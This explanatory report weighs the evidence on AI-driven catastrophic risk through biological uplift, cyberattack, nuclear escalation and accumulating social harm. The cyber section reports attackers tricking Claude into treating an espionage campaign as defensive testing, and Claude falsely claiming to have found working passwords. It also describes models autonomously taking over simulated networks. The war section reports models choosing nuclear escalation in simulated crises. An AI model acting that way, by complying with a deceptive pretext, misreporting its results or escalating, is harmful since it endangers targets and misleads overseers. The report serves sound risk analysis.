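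That makes the main result easy to overstate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The rates they observed were far lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to detect an effect therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial to make a second estimate. It suggests that people with language models succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model and the data. Using language models may therefore have lowered success somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely for these people and these tasks.

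The detailed results mostly suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that partial progress into success.

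The trial covered only one step towards a biological attack, in conditions that were in some ways easier than a real attacker would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a single project. But participants could work only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home, limits that a determined attacker would not have.

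Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

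The forecasters also estimated how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change the risk. If 25% of the people with models succeeded and only 5% of the others, the median risk would be 0.7%. If half of those with models succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Both estimates roughly fit a simple calculation, which assumes that 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from attackers whose chances rise in proportion to the novices' success. The other 0.2 points would come from sources that a beginner's skill hardly affects, such as accidents in professional laboratories, which the survey counted as human-caused. Multiplying only the first part by five gives a total of 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the calculation shows how a fivefold increase in novices' success can raise the total risk much less than fivefold.

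### Why a test score can rise without laboratory success

Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. The test therefore measures how well a model can help someone who already knows how to use it.

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising, such as how to avoid contaminating a dish or recognise unhealthy cells. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Those who used the models more did no better in the cell task, and users came to see the models as less helpful over the eight weeks.

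In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested supplies sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. One wrong component can ruin weeks of work, even when a model gives many good answers that would earn partial credit on a test.

Scores have kept rising since then. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gave results for 13 models on a test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%, against a human expert reference of 31%. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the developer left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. Those may be the questions closest to a beginner's difficulties, such as a dish that looks wrong in a way the beginner cannot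 describe.

### Whether the 2025 trial still applies to current models

The models that participants used at the start of the trial were at least a year and a half old by December 2026. Experiments with people take time to organise, run and publish, and this delay affects other fields too. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the novice trial with 2026 models.

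Whether newer models would help more depends on why the older ones helped so little. Homeland Security Newswire reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Developers know how to reduce such errors, though improving a model's written answers might not help people who lack tacit knowledge.

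Small gains in reliability at each step can also greatly improve the chance of completing a whole project. If a project has 20 steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of finishing without an error is 12%. At 95% per step, it is 36%. This is only an illustration, since people can repeat a failed step, but it shows how laboratory success could stay low for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

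Automation might eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The laboratory tested over 36,000 mixtures, and the project cut the cost of making a standard protein by about 40%. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and an attacker would need access to a similar one.

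After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only slow change. They predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had underestimated models on the virology test and then overestimated them in the laboratory, so their record gives little reason to trust either number. A new trial would be more informative than another survey. Until then, the 2025 result is good evidence about the models available that summer but weak evidence about later ones.

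### Known and novel weapons in the developers' own findings

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. In the June 2026 system card reporting its safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

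This distinction matters for human survival because doctors have experience with known pathogens, some of which have vaccines, and none has come near to killing everyone. A novel pathogen might spread or kill in ways that past outbreaks give no reason to expect. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to need strict safeguards without having reached the threshold most directly relevant to extinction.

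OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar line. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. When OpenAI first applied the High level in biology, to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it was acting as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Such a decision means only that the company could not rule out significant help, though news reports often present it as a finding that the model can make weapons.

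Well-resourced attackers may get more out of a model than novices do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have a laboratory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an exercise in which biologists with advanced training scored higher on planning tasks with a model than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial that measures how much models help experts, though skilled groups would probably be the first to benefit.

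These findings also come from companies that test their own products and set their own thresholds. A company has a commercial reason to find that its model falls below a threshold that would delay a release. But it might also benefit from a reputation for building very powerful systems, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

### Whether the early studies were too speculative

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and found that studies of AI and biological risk were new, often speculative and limited in their methods. One early experiment gave small groups of students access to chatbots and reported that they could gather information about dangerous pathogens. It had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not measure uplift, meaning how much the chatbots helped beyond what the internet already offered. Later studies added one. A RAND experiment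 with 45 participants and an OpenAI experiment with 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but did not publish enough detail for others to assess it.

The criticism was fair in 2024, but it no longer applies to research on knowledge and laboratory skill. Researchers have since compared models with teams of virologists. Hong and colleagues also ran a trial in which they registered their methods in advance, used a control group and hid the group assignments from the people who judged the results. This trial largely met Peppin and colleagues' request for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Its result is also consistent with their suspicion that access to information alone would not help a beginner much.

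The later links in the chain are still open to the charge of speculation. No ethical experiment can test whether someone would release a pathogen or whether it would spread through a city, so estimates for release, spread and response rest on history and judgement. Peppin and colleagues also recommended studying the whole chain, but attempts to do so, such as GovAI's model, still depend on numbers based on expert opinion.

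Their reassurance now looks weaker than their criticism. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, partly because small studies had found no significant effect, but small studies can easily miss a real one. They also thought that the weaknesses of specialised biological design tools limited the danger. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which researchers used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, Hindustan Times reports. The study weakens the argument that AI tools are too unreliable to design a working virus. However, those viruses infect bacteria and could help in developing treatments, so the study is not evidence that anyone can design a virus that could cause a human pandemic.

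### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many ways of making a biological weapon involve ordering custom DNA from a supplier. The supplier can compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. Because this screening restricts access to materials, it works no matter where the buyer got the knowledge, even if it came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove.

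NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a federal agency has verified. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in a laboratory, which will have to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

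The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not bind private buyers without federal funding, so a supplier that serves only such buyers has no obligation to screen anyone. The 0.4% forecast was conditional on major economies legally requiring screening and on AI models being proprietary and protected. This combination does not exist today, so 0.4% should not be quoted as the present risk, or as the effect of DNA screening alone.

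Congress could close part of the gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of the American companies that make synthetic DNA.

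The software also needs regular maintenance. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could evade the software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be harmful, and the screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times.

An American law would not bind DNA suppliers in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers might adopt American standards without a treaty. Large exporters would do so first. But a small supplier that sells only within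 its own country would have no such reason to change, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen its orders.

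## Checking the paths through cyberattack and war

Neither a cyberattack nor a false alarm can kill most of humanity directly. A cyberattack would have to cut people off from water, food and heat for longer than they could survive without them, and a false alarm would have to lead a government to fire weapons it already owns. There is good evidence about the early steps on both paths but very little about the last ones.

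| Path | Link | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | People use AI to break into companies and government offices | Observed |
| Cyberattack | An AI takes over a well-secured network without human help | Simulated, with no human defenders |
| Cyberattack | Attackers disrupt physical services such as power or refrigeration | Observed, with no known role for AI |
| Cyberattack | Power, payments and communications fail for months in many countries at once | Imagined |
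| War | Synthetic content circulates while nuclear powers are fighting | Observed, with no known effect on a decision |
| War | An attacker feeds false data into a nuclear warning system | Imagined, though technical faults have caused false alarms |
| War | Leaders escalate because an AI advised it | Imagined; in simulations, models have played the leaders themselves |
| War | Survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild | Imagined, with computer models of the famine that might follow |

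### Attacks by people using AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company published it on 13 November, after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Anthropic said that the attackers got into a small number of the targets and that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

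The 80 to 90% is AI's share of the labour, so it doesn't mean AI made the campaign five or ten times as damaging. People still chose the targets, and a state's hackers could probably have run a similar campaign without Claude by using more staff. The figures come from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, and some security researchers complained that the company had released too little technical detail for anyone else to check them.

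Those attackers wanted information, and spies usually prefer their victims' systems to keep running. In late 2026, however, several governments reported attacks that interrupted services. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. In Britain, an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, but regular benefit and pension payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The British government had not completed a forensic investigation, so its view that attackers used AI was provisional.

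The European attackers reportedly used an open-source tool in which a language model runs much of the attack. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using the same tool. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. It said that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. AI therefore helps attackers carry out more attacks, which matters if a society can handle ten serious incidents at a time but not a thousand.

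### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, tests how well an AI can carry out a cyberattack alone by having it attack a simulated company network. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover, in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

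| Simulated network | Reported in | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
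| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

Cooling Tower is the most relevant of the three to power and water because it represents an organisation that runs industrial equipment. Mythos Preview had failed there in April, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial ones.

The first two networks had weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder one, with stronger security controls and no planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five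 hours, presumably for the fastest run.

These results need several qualifications. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection but no people watching it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The article also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", which is how AISI had described The Last Ones. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on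 their own.

AISI also estimates how fast this ability grows. It uses a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given rate of success. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at eight months, which means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

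The exact rate is uncertain because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited how much computing each attempt could use, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. The Frontier Model Forum argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends and do not show a sudden jump. Its example is a benchmark of general software engineering, so it does not directly contradict AISI's figures for cyber tasks. Fast growth along an existing trend still leaves defenders with the same problem as a sudden jump.

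A time horizon measures a model's success at breaking into computer systems, but none of the tests measured whether a model could keep a country's services down while thousands of people tried to restore them.

### From a costly attack to a civilisational one

Attackers can already disrupt physical services. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. British and EU governments blame Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity, according to Head Topics' *UK Cyber Chief Warns of AI-Powered Attacks on Critical Infrastructure by 2028*. In October 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration controls in French supermarkets, and temperatures in some units rose above 50°C, according to Eastern Eye's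 *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. Neither outlet mentions any use of AI in these attacks.

An attack could threaten civilisation only if several essential services failed together, because when one fails, the others normally help people cope. A bank that loses power can run on generators if a lorry brings fuel, and a fuel company can take orders by telephone if its website is down. If power, payments and communications all fail, the people repairing any one of them have to work without the other two.

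Accidental blackouts show how severe such failures have been. On 28 April 2025 a technical fault cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal. Card payments and mobile networks failed in many places, but grid operators restored almost all the power by the next morning because the equipment was intact. Recovery took far longer in Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in September 2017. Communications also failed, shops could take only cash, and the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, about one in every 1,100 inhabitants. Puerto Rican society survived, with help from mainland crews and supplies.

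So much depends on the speed of repair, and a simple account of the backlog shows why:

change in backlog each month = equipment newly wrecked − equipment repaired or replaced

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers wreck 300 large transformers and the world's factories can supply 15 replacements a month. Replacing them all takes 20 months. If the attackers can wreck another 15 every month, the backlog never shrinks, and it grows if the factories lose power.

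An attack on this scale would have to destroy equipment, because services that are only switched off can come back in hours. It would have to reach most of the world, or undamaged countries could send help, as the American mainland did. It would also have to continue while defenders disconnected machines and operated them by hand. Differences between countries' equipment make such an attack harder, although shared software is a weakness. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment around the world. Most organisations recovered within days.

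Few attackers would want such an outcome. Criminals need victims who can pay, and a government that ruined the world's electricity supply would ruin its own economy too. States at war might accept more of this damage than in peacetime, but they would aim it at an enemy. This suggests that a cyberattack alone is unlikely to cause unrecoverable collapse. It is more plausible as an existential risk factor that could, for example, delay the response to a pandemic or cut off a government's information in a military crisis.

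### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. They have advantages, such as access to their own source code and permission to test at any hour, and repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker. In a contest that the American defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to examine a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

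After a flaw is found, someone has to install the repair on every affected machine. Suppose a company needs 20 days to do this and attackers need 30 days to learn how to exploit the flaw. The company is safe, and it stays safe if AI makes both ten times faster, because it then needs two days and the attackers need three. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the company's only to 15, because staff still have to test the update and schedule an interruption, the company's machines are exposed for 12 days. Haigh now advises organisations to repair weaknesses within hours.

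Old equipment is the hardest case for defenders, because better AI does little for a water pump whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, critical sectors such as energy depend on systems whose designers never meant to connect them to the internet. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames decades of "tech on the cheap". In a speech reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he complained that organisations postpone upgrades and keep obsolete systems running for one more year.

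British incident counts do not yet show that attackers are winning. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, down from 204 the year before. The fall could partly reflect a change in classification, and the period ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September. The agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, locking an organisation's files and demanding payment.

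Developers can refuse to help attackers who use their own service, but they can't stop attackers from running an open-weight model. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. Haigh says the lag has since narrowed to four to six months, and he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. That date is a projection, since AISI warned earlier in the year that it couldn't tell from the narrowing whether open models would match the largest recent jumps. If Haigh is right, defenders have a few months' head start with each new generation of models.

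The benefits are therefore unequal. A large software company that repairs its products within hours may well end up safer than it was before AI, while a hospital with old machines and two technicians probably becomes easier to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the tools and standards for protecting Britain "already exist", but that using them is now more urgent. For the services that matter most to survival, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage is likely to depend more on money and staff than on the quality of the models.

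### False images and messages in a crisis

AI would not need to give anyone new destructive power to threaten humanity's survival through war, because nine states already have nuclear weapons. A missile fired from one continent can reach another in about half an hour. In that time, officers have to detect it and a leader has to decide how to respond, so false information can do damage before anyone corrects it.

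India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, someone altered footage of the Pakistani military's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, to make him appear to admit losing two fighter jets. The clip drew hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim before fact-checkers exposed it. There is no public evidence that the clip changed either government's decisions, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan's commanders knew which of their aircraft had returned, and India's had their own radar. However, cabinets do not publish their wartime deliberations, so the clip may have had effects that are not public.

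An earlier case, which did not involve AI, went further. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, took it seriously and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and nothing came of it. The incident shows that a crude fake can draw a nuclear threat from a minister, but a public remark is much less serious than an order to prepare missiles.

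A fake is more dangerous if its victims cannot quickly check it with someone they trust. A video of an enemy president declaring war is easy to deny if the two governments have a working direct line, and the incident channel that the United States and China have agreed on could be that line for incidents involving AI. A forged order to a submarine commander who cannot call home would be harder to correct, which is why nuclear forces authenticate orders with secret codes rather than a voice or face.

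### Compromised warning systems

Missile warning systems have raised false alarms even without a cyberattack. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command and seemed to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for their exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

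Separate sensors and a sceptical officer prevented the worst in these cases. An attacker would try to make the false picture convincing, for example by falsifying satellite and radar data at the same time. Nobody has publicly shown that this is possible. The nearest evidence is the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the American weapon systems then under development. In one case, two testers took full control of a system within a day. The systems tested were not nuclear warning systems, which have additional protection and are more isolated from other networks. The Zero Energy result is also weak evidence about nuclear warning systems, since its network belonged to a fictional company.

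Political tension affects how officers interpret an alarm. In an invented example, an alarm is 1,000 times as likely when missiles are coming as when they are not. In quiet times, officers might put the chance of an attack at that moment at one in a million, and the alarm raises it to about 0.1%. During a crisis they might already put it at 1%, and the same alarm raises it to about 91%. A fake video that persuades leaders that war is near can therefore make a later false alarm more dangerous, even if the video has nothing to do with missiles. Estimates that treat the two mechanisms as independent leave out this effect.

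### Leaders who rely on AI advice

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. Even a leader who never lets an AI launch a weapon might depend on it to summarize the enemy's intentions. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite reasons to doubt it.

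Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public doing a short task with nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence of a general human tendency than of how presidents would behave.

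Other researchers have put language models in the leaders' place. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began neutrally, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and gave more severe actions a higher escalation score. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, including arms races when no conflict had begun. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. The models are now several generations old, so the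 study is useful mainly for its design.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended.

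In 95% of Payne's games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although some temporarily reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

The 95% is a share of games that began as nuclear crises and followed rules and a menu of actions that Payne wrote, though news reports can easily present it as a measure of real risk. A model loses nothing when a fictional city is destroyed, and it may have learned from novels and strategy books that a story about a nuclear crisis leads to a nuclear strike. Human leaders have faced several real nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. In both studies the models made every decision themselves, but the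 more plausible danger is that a tired official accepts a model's advice. Measuring that danger would require officials to play the same crisis with and without AI advice.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models simulated teams facing the same decisions as the experts. Their choices resembled the experts' overall but differed significantly in how violent individual actions were, and the differences depended on the model and its instructions. When the researchers had the models simulate a discussion within the team, the imaginary advisers agreed with each other far too readily. An official who asked such a system for a second opinion might therefore not get an independent one.

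### From nuclear war to unrecoverable collapse

A nuclear war could kill far more people than any cyberattack described here. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. The death toll of a large war is therefore very uncertain.

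Even with the estimated five billion deaths, well over a billion people would survive, and RAND's team found no plausible way for a nuclear war to cause extinction. Whether the survivors could rebuild would depend on things that no harvest model includes, such as whether their governments held together and the fighting stopped.

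## Checking whether smaller harms could add up to collapse

Fraud, fake images and lost jobs don't threaten humanity's survival by themselves, but years of such harm might leave a society less able to cope with a war, a pandemic or a long blackout. In one version of this argument, the damage builds up until a shock causes society to collapse. In another, there is no shock, and people slowly lose control of institutions that no longer depend on them.

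### Existing AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, proposed that AI could raise the risk to humanity without matching human intelligence, by shifting power and by damaging the flow of information. They presented the paper a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of their examples involve facial recognition software and recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. Generative AI appears mainly as a source of fake images and video.

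Of the risks between states, they worry most about an arms race. American officials who fear that China will overtake them may neglect safety, cooperate less and spend money on AI that could have gone to preventing pandemics. The fear could have these effects even if a Chinese lead would be harmless.

AI also gives some companies power over governments. In February 2021 Australia proposed a law that would make Facebook and Google pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the parties reached an agreement. This shows that such companies can pressure a government, but not that they can overrule it.

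Citizens may also lose power to their own governments through AI surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found such surveillance in every major region, in both advanced democracies and closed autocracies. If it made a repressive government impossible to remove, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these effects as a diagram, with lines running from AI to six sources of existential risk. Tension between states connects to five of the six, while surveillance connects only to a permanent repressive regime. They therefore suggest that relations between states deserve the most research, but call such deductions "speculative at best" because the lines have no numbers attached, so one strong connection could matter more than five weak ones.

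They also chose to say little about AI's benefits. This limits what the paper can establish, because a condition is a risk factor only if it makes catastrophe more likely on balance. AI that spreads rumours about vaccines and also speeds up vaccine research could raise or lower the total risk. The diagram shows ways AI could add to the risk, but not whether AI increases it overall.

### From a social media feed to a worse pandemic

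One chain in the diagram runs from AI to social media to biological risk. It has five steps when the explanations in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's text are included.

1. A company trains its recommender system to keep people on its site for as long as possible.
2. The system favours posts that provoke strong emotions, especially anger, and false claims spread with them.
3. Users who see mostly one side's claims come to distrust health officials and the government.
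4. When a dangerous disease appears, many of them refuse vaccines, masks or quarantine.
5. The disease spreads further than it would have done, and a pandemic that society could have contained becomes harder to stop.

The Covid-19 pandemic offers some evidence for the middle of this chain. False claims about the vaccines circulated widely on social media, and many people refused them. But distrust of vaccines is older than recommender systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal those systems caused. About 70% of people worldwide still accepted at least one dose. A disease that killed a third of its patients would probably frighten more people into taking precautions, although panic and distrust could make quarantine harder to enforce.

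The final step is the weakest if the outcome has to be existential. Poor cooperation could turn a pandemic that kills one million people into one that kills ten million, but humanity would survive either. Distrust would affect humanity's survival only if it coincided with a pathogen that was already close to ending civilisation, though that possibility is enough to make distrust a risk factor.

A second line from social media leads to what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call compromised political decision-making. Polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and a deadlocked parliament fails to prepare for pandemics or climate change. This would weaken the response to almost any danger, so it could matter more than the direct line to disease, though its effect is harder to measure.

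### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the fullest account of accumulating harm in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligent AI, which lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her example is Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

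Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis is narrower than the decisive path defined earlier, which also includes people releasing an engineered pathogen. She disputes the common assumption, held by Ord among others, that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. She draws a comparison with climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

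Both hypotheses allow for a sudden collapse, but they differ over why it happens. A paperclip machine would destroy even a healthy society, whereas the final shock on an accumulative path would destroy only a society that was already weakened. An investigator could tell them apart by asking whether the same shock would have brought down that society twenty years earlier.

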